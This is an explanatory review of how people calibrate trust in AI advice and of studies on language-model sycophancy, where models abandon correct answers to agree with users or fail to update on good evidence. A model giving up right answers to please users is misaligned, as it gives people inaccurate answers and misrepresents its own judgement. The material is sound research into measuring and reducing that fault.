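Readers judge for themselves how likely an answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared people's confidence in models' answers with the models' own confidence. They call the difference the calibration gap. Their discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones.

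People who read the models' default explanations tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence.

A model can therefore be calibrated while its readers are not. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly and has an internal confidence of 70% in each answer. It explains every answer in three fluent paragraphs, and readers end up 90% sure of each one. The model's calibration error is zero, but its readers are overconfident by 20 percentage points. If the goal is for readers to have accurate beliefs, C should be the reader's confidence, not the model's.

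Developers can directly train a model to match its confidence to its accuracy. Damani and colleagues describe an earlier method that bases the reward on how confident the model sounds to a listener. If the listener is another model, the training helps people only to the extent that they would judge the same words to be equally confident.

To show readers which answers to check, the explanations of doubtful answers have to sound more doubtful than the rest. Shortening every explanation would be easier and might bring readers' average confidence down to 70%, but readers still wouldn't know which answers to check.

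## Matching people's reliance to a system's reliability

Someone who has judged how likely an answer is to be right still has to decide whether to act on it. The judgement is part of trust, which is an attitude, and the decision is reliance, which is an act. Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, designed a game that measures both. Players sort shapes on a conveyor belt with a robot called Otto. They choose what share of the work to give Otto, and every 20 pieces they report how much they trust it. The belt moves too fast for a player to sort more than 80% of the pieces alone. A player who has little trust in Otto because she correctly believes it is slow might still be sensible to give it some work, since she would have missed those pieces anyway.

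Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) note in *Are You Really Sure?* that when people report more trust in a system, they don't necessarily rely on it more appropriately. Researchers therefore have to observe what people do with a system's advice to find out whether they follow it when they should.

### An answer, some advice and a second answer

In the usual experiment, a person answers a question, sees a system's advice, and answers again. The first answer shows what the person would have done alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 used this design.

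If the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right, there are four possible outcomes. Their names in the table are slightly adapted from *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025). The scheme comes from a 2023 paper by Schemmer and colleagues.

| First answer | Advice | The person keeps the first answer | The person switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
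| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct reliance |

Each row gives a rate:

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

relative AI reliance = correct reliance / (correct reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

Relative self-reliance is how often people keep a right answer when the advice is wrong, and relative AI reliance is how often they give up a wrong answer when the advice is right. Ideally, both are 1. Someone who follows the advice in a random 70% of disagreements has a relative AI reliance of 0.7 and a relative self-reliance of 0.3. The two rates add up to 1 for anyone who follows advice at random, whatever the percentage. So the amount by which their sum exceeds 1 is a simple measure of discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong.

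Both rates exclude cases in which the first answer already agrees with the advice, because those cases don't show whether the advice had any influence. Suppose a person never looks at a system's advice, each is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent. They will still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. A researcher who counted agreement as reliance would conclude that the person relies on the system most of the time, although the person's relative AI reliance is zero.

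Many researchers still count such cases. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 studies used what they call the traditional view, ten used the two rates, and two used a scheme based on whether the technology's influence was beneficial or harmful. If a person's first answer, the advice and the final answer are all wrong, this is over-reliance under the traditional view, but the two rates exclude it. In Raees and Papangelis's table, reliance is appropriate under the traditional view whenever the final answer is right, so the person who never looks at the advice would score 80% for appropriate reliance.

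Some experiments don't record the answers people would give before seeing the system's advice. For these, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares people who saw the advice with a control group who didn't. If 60% of the control group and 80% of the advised group give the system's answer, half of the people who could have moved towards it did so, and the acceptance rate is 50%. When the whole control group agrees with the system, the method sets the acceptance rate to zero. This makes people look less willing to take advice than they are, because nobody had a chance to accept it.

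*More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with advice from several AI systems, reports the two rates together with accuracy in cases of initial disagreement. With only two possible answers, this accuracy is

p × relative AI reliance + (1 − p) × relative self-reliance,

where p is the share of disagreements in which the advice is right. The same two rates can therefore give different accuracies in experiments with better or worse advice.

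### Judging the decision instead of the outcome

A doctor follows a system that is right in 95% of cases like her patient's, but this time it is wrong. The table above would count her decision as over-reliance, although she should follow the system again in a similar case. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to calling reliance appropriate only when the advice was right, because people seldom know whether the advice is right when they decide.

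Grading by outcomes can also lead researchers to the wrong remedy. Suppose a system is right in 80 of its 100 disagreements with a person over yes-or-no questions, and she follows it in a random 90 of them. On average, she follows 72 right recommendations and 18 wrong ones, and rejects eight right ones and two wrong ones. Following the system every time would reduce her mistakes from 26 to 20, but because 18 of the 26 come from over-reliance, researchers might conclude that she should follow it less. Guo and colleagues point out that several published experiments have this pattern. People did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they relied on it too little, but most of their errors came from accepting wrong advice.

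Counting outcomes also treats all errors alike, even though following a system that is much less likely to be right than you are is a bigger mistake than following one that is only slightly less likely to be right.

### From reliance level to discrimination loss

Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person's final choice is the system's recommendation when that recommendation differs from the person's initial choice. They then compare the person's score with the scores of an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the same two answers.

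The rational baseline, S₀, is the best score the ideal decision-maker can get without looking at individual cases. It equals the score of the person alone or the system alone, whichever is better. People working with a system often fail to reach even this baseline. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

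The rational benchmark, S₁, is the best score for someone who sees each case and both answers and knows how likely each answer is to be right, given that information. This ideal decision-maker applies the threshold rule to each case. The appropriate reliance level is the share of disagreements in which they follow the system. The difference S₁ − S₀ is the most that anyone can gain by combining the two sources.

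To separate two kinds of error, Guo and colleagues also calculate S(γ), the best possible score for someone with reliance level γ. This person has to follow the system as often as the real person does, but chooses the best cases for it. If the real person's score is A, then

reliance loss = (S₁ − S(γ)) / (S₁ − S₀),

discrimination loss = (S(γ) − A) / (S₁ − S₀).

Reliance loss comes from following the system too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Together they equal the shortfall from the benchmark as a share of the possible gain.

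People can follow a system's recommendations as often as the system is right and still make poor decisions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow two-thirds of its recommendations. They are always right if they reject only wrong recommendations, but right just a third of the time if they reject only right ones.

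Suppose a volunteer and an app each judge whether an owl is calling in garden recordings. They disagree about 100 recordings, of which 50 are clear and 50 are windy. The app is right in 90% of the disagreements about clear recordings and in 30% of those about windy ones. The best policy is to follow it on clear recordings only, which gives 45 + 35 = 80 right answers. Always following the app gives 45 + 15 = 60, and never following it gives 40. The baseline is therefore 60, the benchmark is 80, and the possible gain is 20. (Recordings on which they agree add the same amount to every score, so they don't affect either loss.)

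| Listener | Follows the app on clear, windy recordings | Reliance level | Right answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 50, 0 | 50% | 80 | 0% | 0% |
| Muddled | 35, 15 | 50% | 62 | 0% | 90% |
| Slightly too trusting | 50, 10 | 60% | 76 | 20% | 0% |
| Always follows | 50, 50 | 100% | 60 | 100% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 25, 25 | 50% | 50 | 0% | 150% |

The muddled listener relies on the app exactly as often as she should but loses 90% of the possible gain, while the slightly too trusting listener relies on it too often and loses only 20%. A developer who checked only how often each listener relies on the app would pass the muddled listener and fail the one who loses less.

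Even the ideal listener would look flawed if graded by outcomes. She follows 45 of the app's 60 right answers and keeps 35 of her own 40 right answers, so her relative AI reliance is 0.75 and her relative self-reliance is 0.875. She can't avoid her 20 mistakes unless something besides wind distinguishes the recordings.

The two losses don't always indicate the right remedy, however. The listener who always follows the app has no discrimination loss, because she never chooses between cases, so all her loss counts as reliance loss. But following the app less will help her only if she first learns to notice the wind, so that she can tell which recordings suit the app. If she rejects its advice at random, her score will fall from 60 towards the coin-tosser's 50.

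### Estimating the benchmark

In a real experiment, the researcher wouldn't know that the app is right on 90% of clear recordings. Each case may also be unique, so there is no record of how often the system was right on identical cases. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower estimate of the benchmark.

The upper estimate comes from treating the data as if they were the whole truth. If a case appears only once and the system was right, the ideal decision-maker knows that the system would be right. The lower estimate comes from grouping similar cases and using the average result for each group, after checking on separate data that the groups aren't too small.

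The upper estimate reintroduces the hindsight that Guo and colleagues object to. In the owl example, it would credit the ideal listener with all 100 right answers and set the appropriate reliance level at 60%, the share of disagreements in which the app was right. The muddled listener would then appear to rely on the app too little, with a reliance loss of 25% and a discrimination loss of 70%. Guo and colleagues used the upper estimate for their main analyses of earlier experiments, but report that the lower one supported their conclusions.

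The framework also requires the final answer to be one of the two recommendations, so it doesn't suit someone who estimates a house price at £300,000, sees a system's estimate of £400,000, and settles on £340,000.

### What earlier experiments had missed

Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked people to answer multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Some participants also saw explanations of the AI's recommendations. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone in every condition, but explanations did not significantly improve their performance. Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance, because explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

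Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and agreed that people had followed the AI too often in every condition, but found that this lowered their scores very little. The scores were far below the benchmark mainly because people followed the AI on the wrong questions.

Over-reliance can do this little harm if the extra cases are close calls. If a person follows a system in ten additional cases where it has a 48% chance of being right and she has a 52% chance, she gets only 0.4 fewer answers right on average. Persuading Bansal's participants to trust the AI less in general would therefore have gained them little. They needed help recognising which of its answers were likely to be wrong.

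In a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Lai and Tan reported that participants did better with more help from an AI. The reanalysis showed that in almost every condition, they would have done even better by accepting all its recommendations. The AI was so much more accurate than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained only marginally from also considering their judgements.

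Such an experiment can show whether people defer to a better judge, but it is a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together. A small possible gain also makes the two losses hard to interpret, because both are divided by that gain. If the benchmark is one percentage point above the baseline, a person who scores five points below the benchmark has a total loss of 500%.

### When a system's errors all lean one way

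People may find it harder to use a system whose errors mostly favour one answer. Von Felten and colleagues tested this with 46 adults in the UK, who judged from lists of symptoms whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The researchers told them that colds were the most common human disease and that dengue was very rare in Europe. Each participant judged 60 patients with advice from a balanced model, trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, and 60 with advice from an unbalanced model, trained mostly on dengue cases. The researchers selected 30 right and 30 wrong recommendations from each model, so both were equally accurate in the experiment.

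| | Balanced model | Unbalanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Sum of the two rates, minus 1 | 0.13 | −0.13 |

With the unbalanced model, participants kept more of their right answers but rarely accepted right advice. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that some people noticed the model's bias and stopped relying on it altogether. The last row, which is not in their paper, suggests a further problem. Participants gave up a right answer in 25% of the cases where the advice was wrong, but corrected a wrong answer in only 12% of the cases where it was right. Ignoring the advice completely would have brought the figure up to zero. (The comparison is rough, because the two rates come from different patients.)

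Results with the balanced model were better but still modest. Von Felten and colleagues take 0.33 as the chance level for three diseases, and they classify the 20 of 46 participants who scored above it on both rates as "collaborative" with this model. But someone who tossed a coin to decide whether to accept each recommendation would score about 0.5 on both rates and also count as collaborative.

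Participants also saw worse advice than the models usually give. On test cases, the balanced model was right 82% of the time and the unbalanced one 73%, but the advice in the experiment was right only 50% of the time. Participants who learned to be wary of it may have been reacting sensibly.

The experiment also examined base-rate neglect, or giving too little weight to how common something is. Before seeing advice, participants chose dengue less often than a cold, as they should have, but they chose influenza about as often as a cold. After advice from the unbalanced model, the odds of choosing dengue over a cold were twice as high as they would have been if that model had the same effect as the balanced one. Over time, participants using the unbalanced model also chose dengue more often in their first answers, before they saw the advice for that patient, while participants using the balanced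 model chose it less often. Von Felten and colleagues added the analysis of changes over time after registering their plan, so it needs confirmation.

If this holds up, the usual experiment has a weakness, because it treats the first answer as what the person would have done without the system. After dozens of cases, the system may have influenced that answer too. A participant who has learned to overdiagnose dengue will often agree with the unbalanced model from the start. Those cases are excluded from both rates, even though they include errors the model caused.

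### Explanations and confidence displays

Designers have tried many ways to improve reliance, but a rise in accuracy doesn't show that people have become better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose a system is right in 60% of its disagreements with people over yes-or-no questions. If people go from following a random 50% of its advice to following a random 80%, their accuracy in disagreements rises from 50% to 56%, though only their level of reliance has changed. Their reliance matches the system's reliability better case by case only if they accept more right advice without a corresponding rise in wrong advice accepted, or reject more wrong advice without a corresponding rise in right advice rejected.

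Explanations often change only how much people rely on a system. Mishra and colleagues tested explanations in a preregistered experiment with 240 people, who judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants saw an explanation in words, some saw the separate assessments based on the photographs and the specifications, some saw both, and some saw only the combined advice. Explanations improved the accuracy of people's decisions by making them follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong. Since the AI was right 75% of the time, following it more could raise accuracy even if people got no better at telling right advice from wrong.

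Showing the separate assessments also made people follow the advice more, but only when the two assessments agreed. When they conflicted, seeing the conflict didn't change people's decisions. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, which means agreement was no evidence that the advice was right.

The participants' mistake was understandable, since two sources that agree are often more reliable than two that don't. In such a system, the same display might improve discrimination. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict and telling users what a conflict means for the system's reliability.

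Their results fit earlier findings. They cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the predictions didn't improve it further. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which more information about a model made users worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes, possibly because there was too much to take in. The type of explanation may matter, though. Raees and Papangelis list explanations based on examples or feature importance as having no effect on appropriate reliance, and deductive explanations, which give a logical argument for the answer, as helpful.

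A confidence display seems better suited to the problem because the confidence it shows can vary from case to case. If the app gave 90% confidence on clear recordings and 30% on windy ones, the volunteer would know when to follow it. But Ma and colleagues describe mixed results. In several studies, people followed an AI more when its confidence was higher, but their final decisions were no more accurate.

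Ma and colleagues think this is partly because people also need to know how likely they themselves are to be right. Someone with a 60% chance of being right should defer to a system that displays 70%, but she won't if she believes her own chance is 90%. They tried three ways to correct people's self-confidence: asking them to consider why they might be wrong, asking them to think of their answers as bets, and giving them feedback on their calibration. The first and third brought confidence closer to accuracy, although people found the first more demanding and liked it less.

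In a further experiment, calibrating people's self-confidence improved their performance with AI advice. They rejected right advice less often, but their acceptance of wrong advice didn't fall. If it stayed the same, they got better at telling right advice from wrong. If it rose, at least part of the change was that they relied on the advice more overall.

### Stated accuracy and thinking first

In Lai and Tan's experiment, people who were told the AI's accuracy did better than people who saw heatmaps, which highlight the words that influenced its recommendation. Guo and colleagues found that the two groups had similar reliance losses, but the group told the accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss. Although the accuracy figure was the same for every case, it may have reduced this loss because people could compare it with how sure they were about each case and keep their own answer only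 when they were surer. The AI was far better than the participants, so the same information may help less when the two are closely matched.

Another approach is to make people think before they accept advice. Fogliato and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested. One group saw the AI's recommendation immediately, while the other had to answer first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, the group that answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first therefore brought overall reliance closer to the right level but didn't help people choose when to rely on the AI.

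Researchers call stronger measures of this kind cognitive forcing, meaning any design that makes it harder to accept advice without thinking. Raees and Papangelis list it among the interventions with a positive effect, and Mishra and colleagues report that it reduces over-reliance but takes more effort. Lower over-reliance isn't enough to show a better match, because people who reject all advice never over-rely. A study also has to check whether people reject correct advice more often. In Raees and Papangelis's review, eight studies measured under-reliance, and ten measured relative AI reliance, which falls if people start to reject correct advice.

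The evidence on second opinions is similarly uncertain. Raees and Papangelis class them as helpful too, but Mishra and colleagues describe a study in which a second opinion that disagreed with the AI made people rely on the AI less, whether the AI was right or wrong.

It is also unclear whether any of these results hold outside experiments. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used novices and seven used simulated AI, and Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among their 96 papers. Raees and Papangelis also report that people are less likely to over-rely on AI when a mistake would have serious consequences, such as sending their boss an unprofessional email, than when they are judging the mood of a tweet. A prompt to think first may therefore help a bored participant more than a professional who already has good reason to check the AI's output.

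## Matching agreement to the strength of the evidence

When a user disputes an assistant's answer, the assistant is the one receiving advice. It reads a claim that contradicts its first answer, then gives a second. Like the people in the reliance experiments, it can keep a wrong answer or give up a right one.

In many tests of sycophancy, the user is always wrong. A model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score, so these tests can't detect a model that keeps its wrong answers when corrected. In an invented example, users offer an assistant 100 corrections with good evidence and 100 with none, and the developer tries two ways of training the assistant.

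| Assistant | Accepts with good evidence | Accepts with no evidence | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 75% |
| Trained to resist users | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 35% |
| Trained to weigh evidence | 90 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 55% |

Both trained assistants would score equally well on a test that used only the unsupported corrections. But across all 200 corrections, the assistant that resists users mishandles 70, as many as before training, because it has exchanged one kind of mistake for the other. The assistant that weighs evidence mishandles only 30, although it agrees with users more often than the resistant one.

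The assistant should therefore aim to move towards a claim as far as the evidence warrants, not to agree less often. In simple cases, one can calculate how far that is.

### How far a claim should move a belief

Consider a question with two possible answers, A and B. A model assigns A a probability of 90%, and then a source tells it that the answer is B. The initial odds in favour of A are 0.9/0.1 = 9. If the source is right 60% of the time, it names B 60% of the time when B is correct and 40% of the time when A is. Its claim therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 in favour of B. Dividing 9 by 1.5 leaves odds of 6, so the model should still assign A a probability of 6/7, or about 86%.

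If the source is right 95% of the time, the ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19. The odds fall to 9/19, so the model should be only about 32% sure of A and should change its answer to B. The table shows how sure of A a model should be after hearing that the answer is B.

| Source's accuracy | Likelihood ratio | Model was 60% sure | Model was 90% sure | Model was 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
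| 60% | 1.5 | 50% | 86% | 98.5% |
| 80% | 4 | 27% | 69% | 96% |
| 95% | 19 | 7% | 32% | 84% |

The model should change its answer when the source's accuracy is higher than the model's own confidence. This rule works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that assigns 99% confidence to answers that are right only 80% of the time will keep its answer too often, even if it updates perfectly.

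The calculation also assumes that the source is right equally often whichever answer is correct. A user who asks "Are you sure?" after every answer breaks this assumption. The question is just as likely after a right answer as after a wrong one, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the model shouldn't change its confidence.

Finally, the source's errors have to be independent of the model's. Suppose that out of 100 questions the model gets ten wrong and the source gets five wrong, and they share four of those mistakes. They then disagree on seven questions, and the source is right on six of them. After a disagreement, the model should be only 14% (1/7) sure of its answer, rather than 32%. When two parties tend to make the same mistakes, a disagreement is even stronger evidence for the more accurate one's answer.

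With more than two options, a claim can be stronger evidence than the source's accuracy suggests. If there are k options and the source's errors fall evenly on the wrong ones, the likelihood ratio for the option it names is

r(k − 1)/(1 − r),

where r is the source's accuracy. A source that is right 20% of the time has a ratio of 0.25 on a two-option question, so its claim is evidence against the answer it gives. On a ten-option question the ratio is 2.25, which is weak evidence in favour.

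### Models give more weight to better sources

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether models respond to a claim's apparent support or only to the user's wishes. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test with up to ten options. For each question a model answered correctly, they added a sentence endorsing a wrong option and varied who endorsed it. To make the endorsement plausible, they chose the wrong option that another model rated highest.

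Models adopted the wrong option far more often when the prompt attributed it to a professor, a textbook or several independent sources than when the user believed it. They followed the user somewhat more often than they followed an unnamed friend. When the prompt gave the source's past accuracy as 20%, 50% or 90%, models followed the source more often at higher accuracies. When the user and a more trustworthy source endorsed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

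Shapira and colleagues conclude that factual sycophancy is a fault in a useful process they call in-context updating, in which a model revises its answer in light of information in the prompt. To test the rival explanation that models agree with users to win their approval, the researchers told models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's wrong claim moved the models by a similar amount in both conditions. The models could use the same instruction in a points game where the best choice depended on who was reading, so they had understood it. This is good evidence that models aren't adjusting their answers to the audience, but approval could still be the original cause. Training on users' ratings might have created a habit of deference that persists when no user is watching.

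An assistant that follows a false claim from a 90% accurate source hasn't necessarily made a mistake, since it should judge evidence by what it could have known before the outcome. The experiment shows that models shift more toward claims from more reliable sources, but not that they shift by the right amount, which would require knowing how sure each model was at the start.

### When less sycophancy means less learning

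In a further comparison, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models had answered wrongly, and had the user or a credible source suggest the right answer, so that half of all suggestions were now right. Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5, so it looks much less sycophantic. But Opus 5 also adopted a credible source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

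A model that accepted all the right suggestions and no others would have an acceptance rate of 50%. If right and wrong suggestions count equally, Opus 5 must have rejected at least 46% of the right suggestions from credible sources, and Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96% of the wrong ones. Sonnet 5 distinguished more between users and credible sources, with a difference of 20 percentage points compared with six for Opus 5. Neither model is clearly better at matching agreement to evidence, though a test of deference to users alone would strongly favour Opus 5.

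The difference between the models might only mean that Opus 5 was surer of its first answers, so Shapira and colleagues also tried to make each model less sycophantic and compared its behavior with and without the change. They used prompts that warned only about the user's opinions and, on two small open-weight models, steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it writes. Both methods made the models less likely to adopt the positions of both users and credible sources. The two drops correlated at 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open-weight ones. These correlations show that a warning about users tends to make a model less responsive to textbooks as well, though not that the two drops were equally large.

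Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, had found a similar problem in three older models. They took 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly and added a remark in which the user gave the right answer but said they were unsure. Models fine-tuned to disagree with mistaken users accepted only 27.4 to 46.7% of these valid corrections. They don't report a rate for untreated models, but models that were only prompted to reason step by step accepted 60.9 to 75.2%.

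A hesitant correction from an unknown user is weak evidence, so a model with no other evidence could reasonably reject many such corrections. But the model can also rework the question with the suggested answer in mind, so a very low acceptance rate suggests that the fine-tuned models often dismissed corrections without checking them.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave models stronger evidence. If a model's first answer was right, the user proposed a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. If the first answer was wrong, the model received information supporting the right answer, presented either as a reference note or as the user's opinion. The table shows how often each model changed its answer, averaged over four datasets.

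| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a note | Corrected a wrong answer after the same note as the user's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The two Llama models gave up right answers under pressure more often than they corrected wrong ones after reading evidence. This comparison is rough, because the questions they got wrong were probably harder. All four models gave the same note less weight when it appeared as the user's opinion. That is reasonable for a historical fact, because a reference note is usually more reliable than a stranger's memory. It makes less sense for the mathematics problems, where the note was a worked solution that the model could check, yet Gemma's correction rate on those problems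 still fell from 75.9% to 51.9%.

Ma and colleagues then trained the models to keep right answers under pressure. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response over another. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama-3.1 gave up right answers 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also corrected wrong ones 48.9 to 53.7 points less often. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since on questions about little-known people and things the same training reduced yielding by 41.9 points and increased correction by about ten. Qwen3-8B, which had seldom yielded before this training, became more likely to yield on all four datasets.

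### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

Deference to users and responsiveness to evidence might decrease together because they depend on the same parts of a model. Shapira and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by setting 1,000 of each model's billions of weights to zero. They chose the weights whose removal they estimated would most reduce the probability of the model's sycophantic answers, sparing those that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions. They did not use examples of outside sources to choose the weights.

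On new questions with the same wording, the share of answers that Llama changed under the user's influence fell from 57.4% to 37.5%, and Qwen's fell from 51.3% to 29.4%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size left both shares almost unchanged. The models' scores on reading, general knowledge and programming also stayed close to their original levels, so the removal hadn't simply damaged the models.

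But the models also became less responsive to reliable sources. The table shows how far each model moved towards a claim, measured as the change in the natural log of the odds it gave the claimed answer.

| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer from the user | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Right answer from a reliable source | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

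In Llama, harmful movement towards the user fell by 35% and useful movement towards reliable sources fell by 53%. In Qwen, they fell by 42% and 25%. The same procedure therefore made Llama less selective and Qwen more selective.

Some of the lost movement may have been excessive to begin with. The change in a model's log odds equals the logarithm of the likelihood ratio it implicitly uses. If a source is right 90% of the time on a four-option question, that ratio is 27, so the log odds should change by 3.3. Before the removal, Llama moved by 5.59 in response to a user's unsupported opinion, which would be appropriate only if users were right about 99% of the time. After the removal, it moved by 2.86 in response to correct claims from reliable sources, not far below 3.3. This comparison is only approximate, because the probabilities models assign to answer letters can be extreme. For example,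 Qwen's two figures from before the removal correspond to ratios of more than ten million.

Shapira and colleagues also chose 1,000 weights using only claims from reliable sources, and about a third were the same as before. Repeating the original selection with new examples of sycophancy gave an overlap of 70 to 85%, so a third is substantial but far from complete. Deference to users and useful updating share some weights, and the weights they don't share may allow a more selective treatment.

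### Using the model's own probabilities

Multiple-choice questions have answer keys, but many of the questions people ask assistants don't. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, took the standard from the model itself. Their tasks were predicting how a conversation will end, judging whether an action is moral, and judging whether it is acceptable in a given country. They asked a model for the probability of an outcome X, the probability of a piece of evidence E if X is true, and the probability of E if X is false. By Bayes' rule, its probability for X after learning E should be

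P(E|X)P(X) / [P(E|X)P(X) + P(E|not X)(1 − P(X))].

They then asked for that probability directly, using three versions of the prompt. The first gave only the evidence, the second added that a person with a common first name believed X, and the third had the user say "I believe" X. If a model gives X a higher probability when a stranger believes it, the model may be treating the opinion as evidence. Any further increase when the user believes X counts as deference. The table gives the changes in log odds.

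| Model | Effect of a stranger's opinion | Extra effect when it is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

All six models moved further when the opinion came from the user than when it came from a stranger. The extra effect would take the smallest Llama from 50% to 76%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 50% to 52%. The stranger condition matters a lot for judging GPT-4o mini, because about four-fifths of its total movement occurred whoever the opinion came from. A test without that condition would have counted all of the movement as deference to the user.

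The comparison assumes that the user and the stranger are equally well informed. But a user who took part in a conversation may know better than a stranger how it will end, so it could be reasonable for a model to give her opinion more weight.

### When sycophancy cancels out stubbornness

Atwell and colleagues also measured how far each model's final probability was from the probability implied by its own numbers. Even with no opinions in the prompt, the typical error was between 20 and 45 percentage points. Adding the user's opinion sometimes reduced the error.

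Suppose a model's own numbers imply that it should move from 50% to 75% after reading some evidence, but it stops at 60%. The user then says she believes the claim, and the model moves to 72%. Its error has fallen from 15 points to three, but only because it deferred to her. If she had said she disbelieved the claim, an equally strong push in log odds would have taken the model down to 47%, and its error would have grown to 28 points. Updating too little on evidence and deferring to users can therefore offset each other when users happen to agree with the evidence.

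In the experiments, sycophancy reduced every model's error when the model had moved its probability too little, and increased it when the model had already moved too far. The increase is true by definition, because raising a probability that is already too high takes it further from the right value. The reduction is more informative, because a large shift could have taken the models far past the right value. Across all cases, the two effects largely cancelled out. When the models gave a single estimate, the user's opinion significantly increased the error of the two Llama models and had no significant effect on the other four. When Atwell and colleagues used five estimates per question, the user's opinion significantly reduced GPT-4o mini's error.

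A developer who trained away GPT-4o mini's deference might therefore find that its probabilities got worse. The developer would then need to correct its stubbornness as well, rather than keep the deference.

The standard also includes the evidence but not the user's opinion, so it implicitly gives the opinion a likelihood ratio of 1. Atwell and colleagues themselves say that a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as evidence, but if a model had otherwise updated correctly, any warranted response to an informed user's opinion would count as error.

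### Coherence is not accuracy

A more basic objection is that a coherent model can still be wrong, for example if it consistently overestimates how well horoscopes predict the future.

Atwell and colleagues accept this and describe their standard as one of coherence. This standard can still reveal errors, because correct probabilities obey Bayes' rule. If a model's probabilities violate the rule, at least one of them must be wrong. The method can't identify which one, and it can't detect errors that are consistent with one another.

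When outcomes are known, Atwell and colleagues correct the model's initial probabilities and apply the same correction to its final ones. Suppose a model starts at 80% and ends at 90%, but the claims it rates 80% likely are true only 60% of the time. The correction lowers its initial odds from 4 to 1.5, a factor of 1.5/4. Multiplying its final odds by the same factor lowers them from 9 to about 3.4, which is a probability of 77%. Correcting only the initial probabilities increased the models' inconsistency, while correcting both reduced it.

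This answers only part of the objection. The correction barely changes the likelihood ratio the model acts on, which was 9/4 = 2.25 before and is 3.4/1.5 ≈ 2.27 after. If the model gave horoscopes too much weight before, it still does. Checking whether it does requires past cases in which someone recorded both the evidence and the outcome.

### Tests that need no agreed answer

Another approach is to vary the user's opinion while keeping the evidence the same. Unchanged evidence can't justify a change in the model's answer, so nobody has to decide how strong the evidence is.

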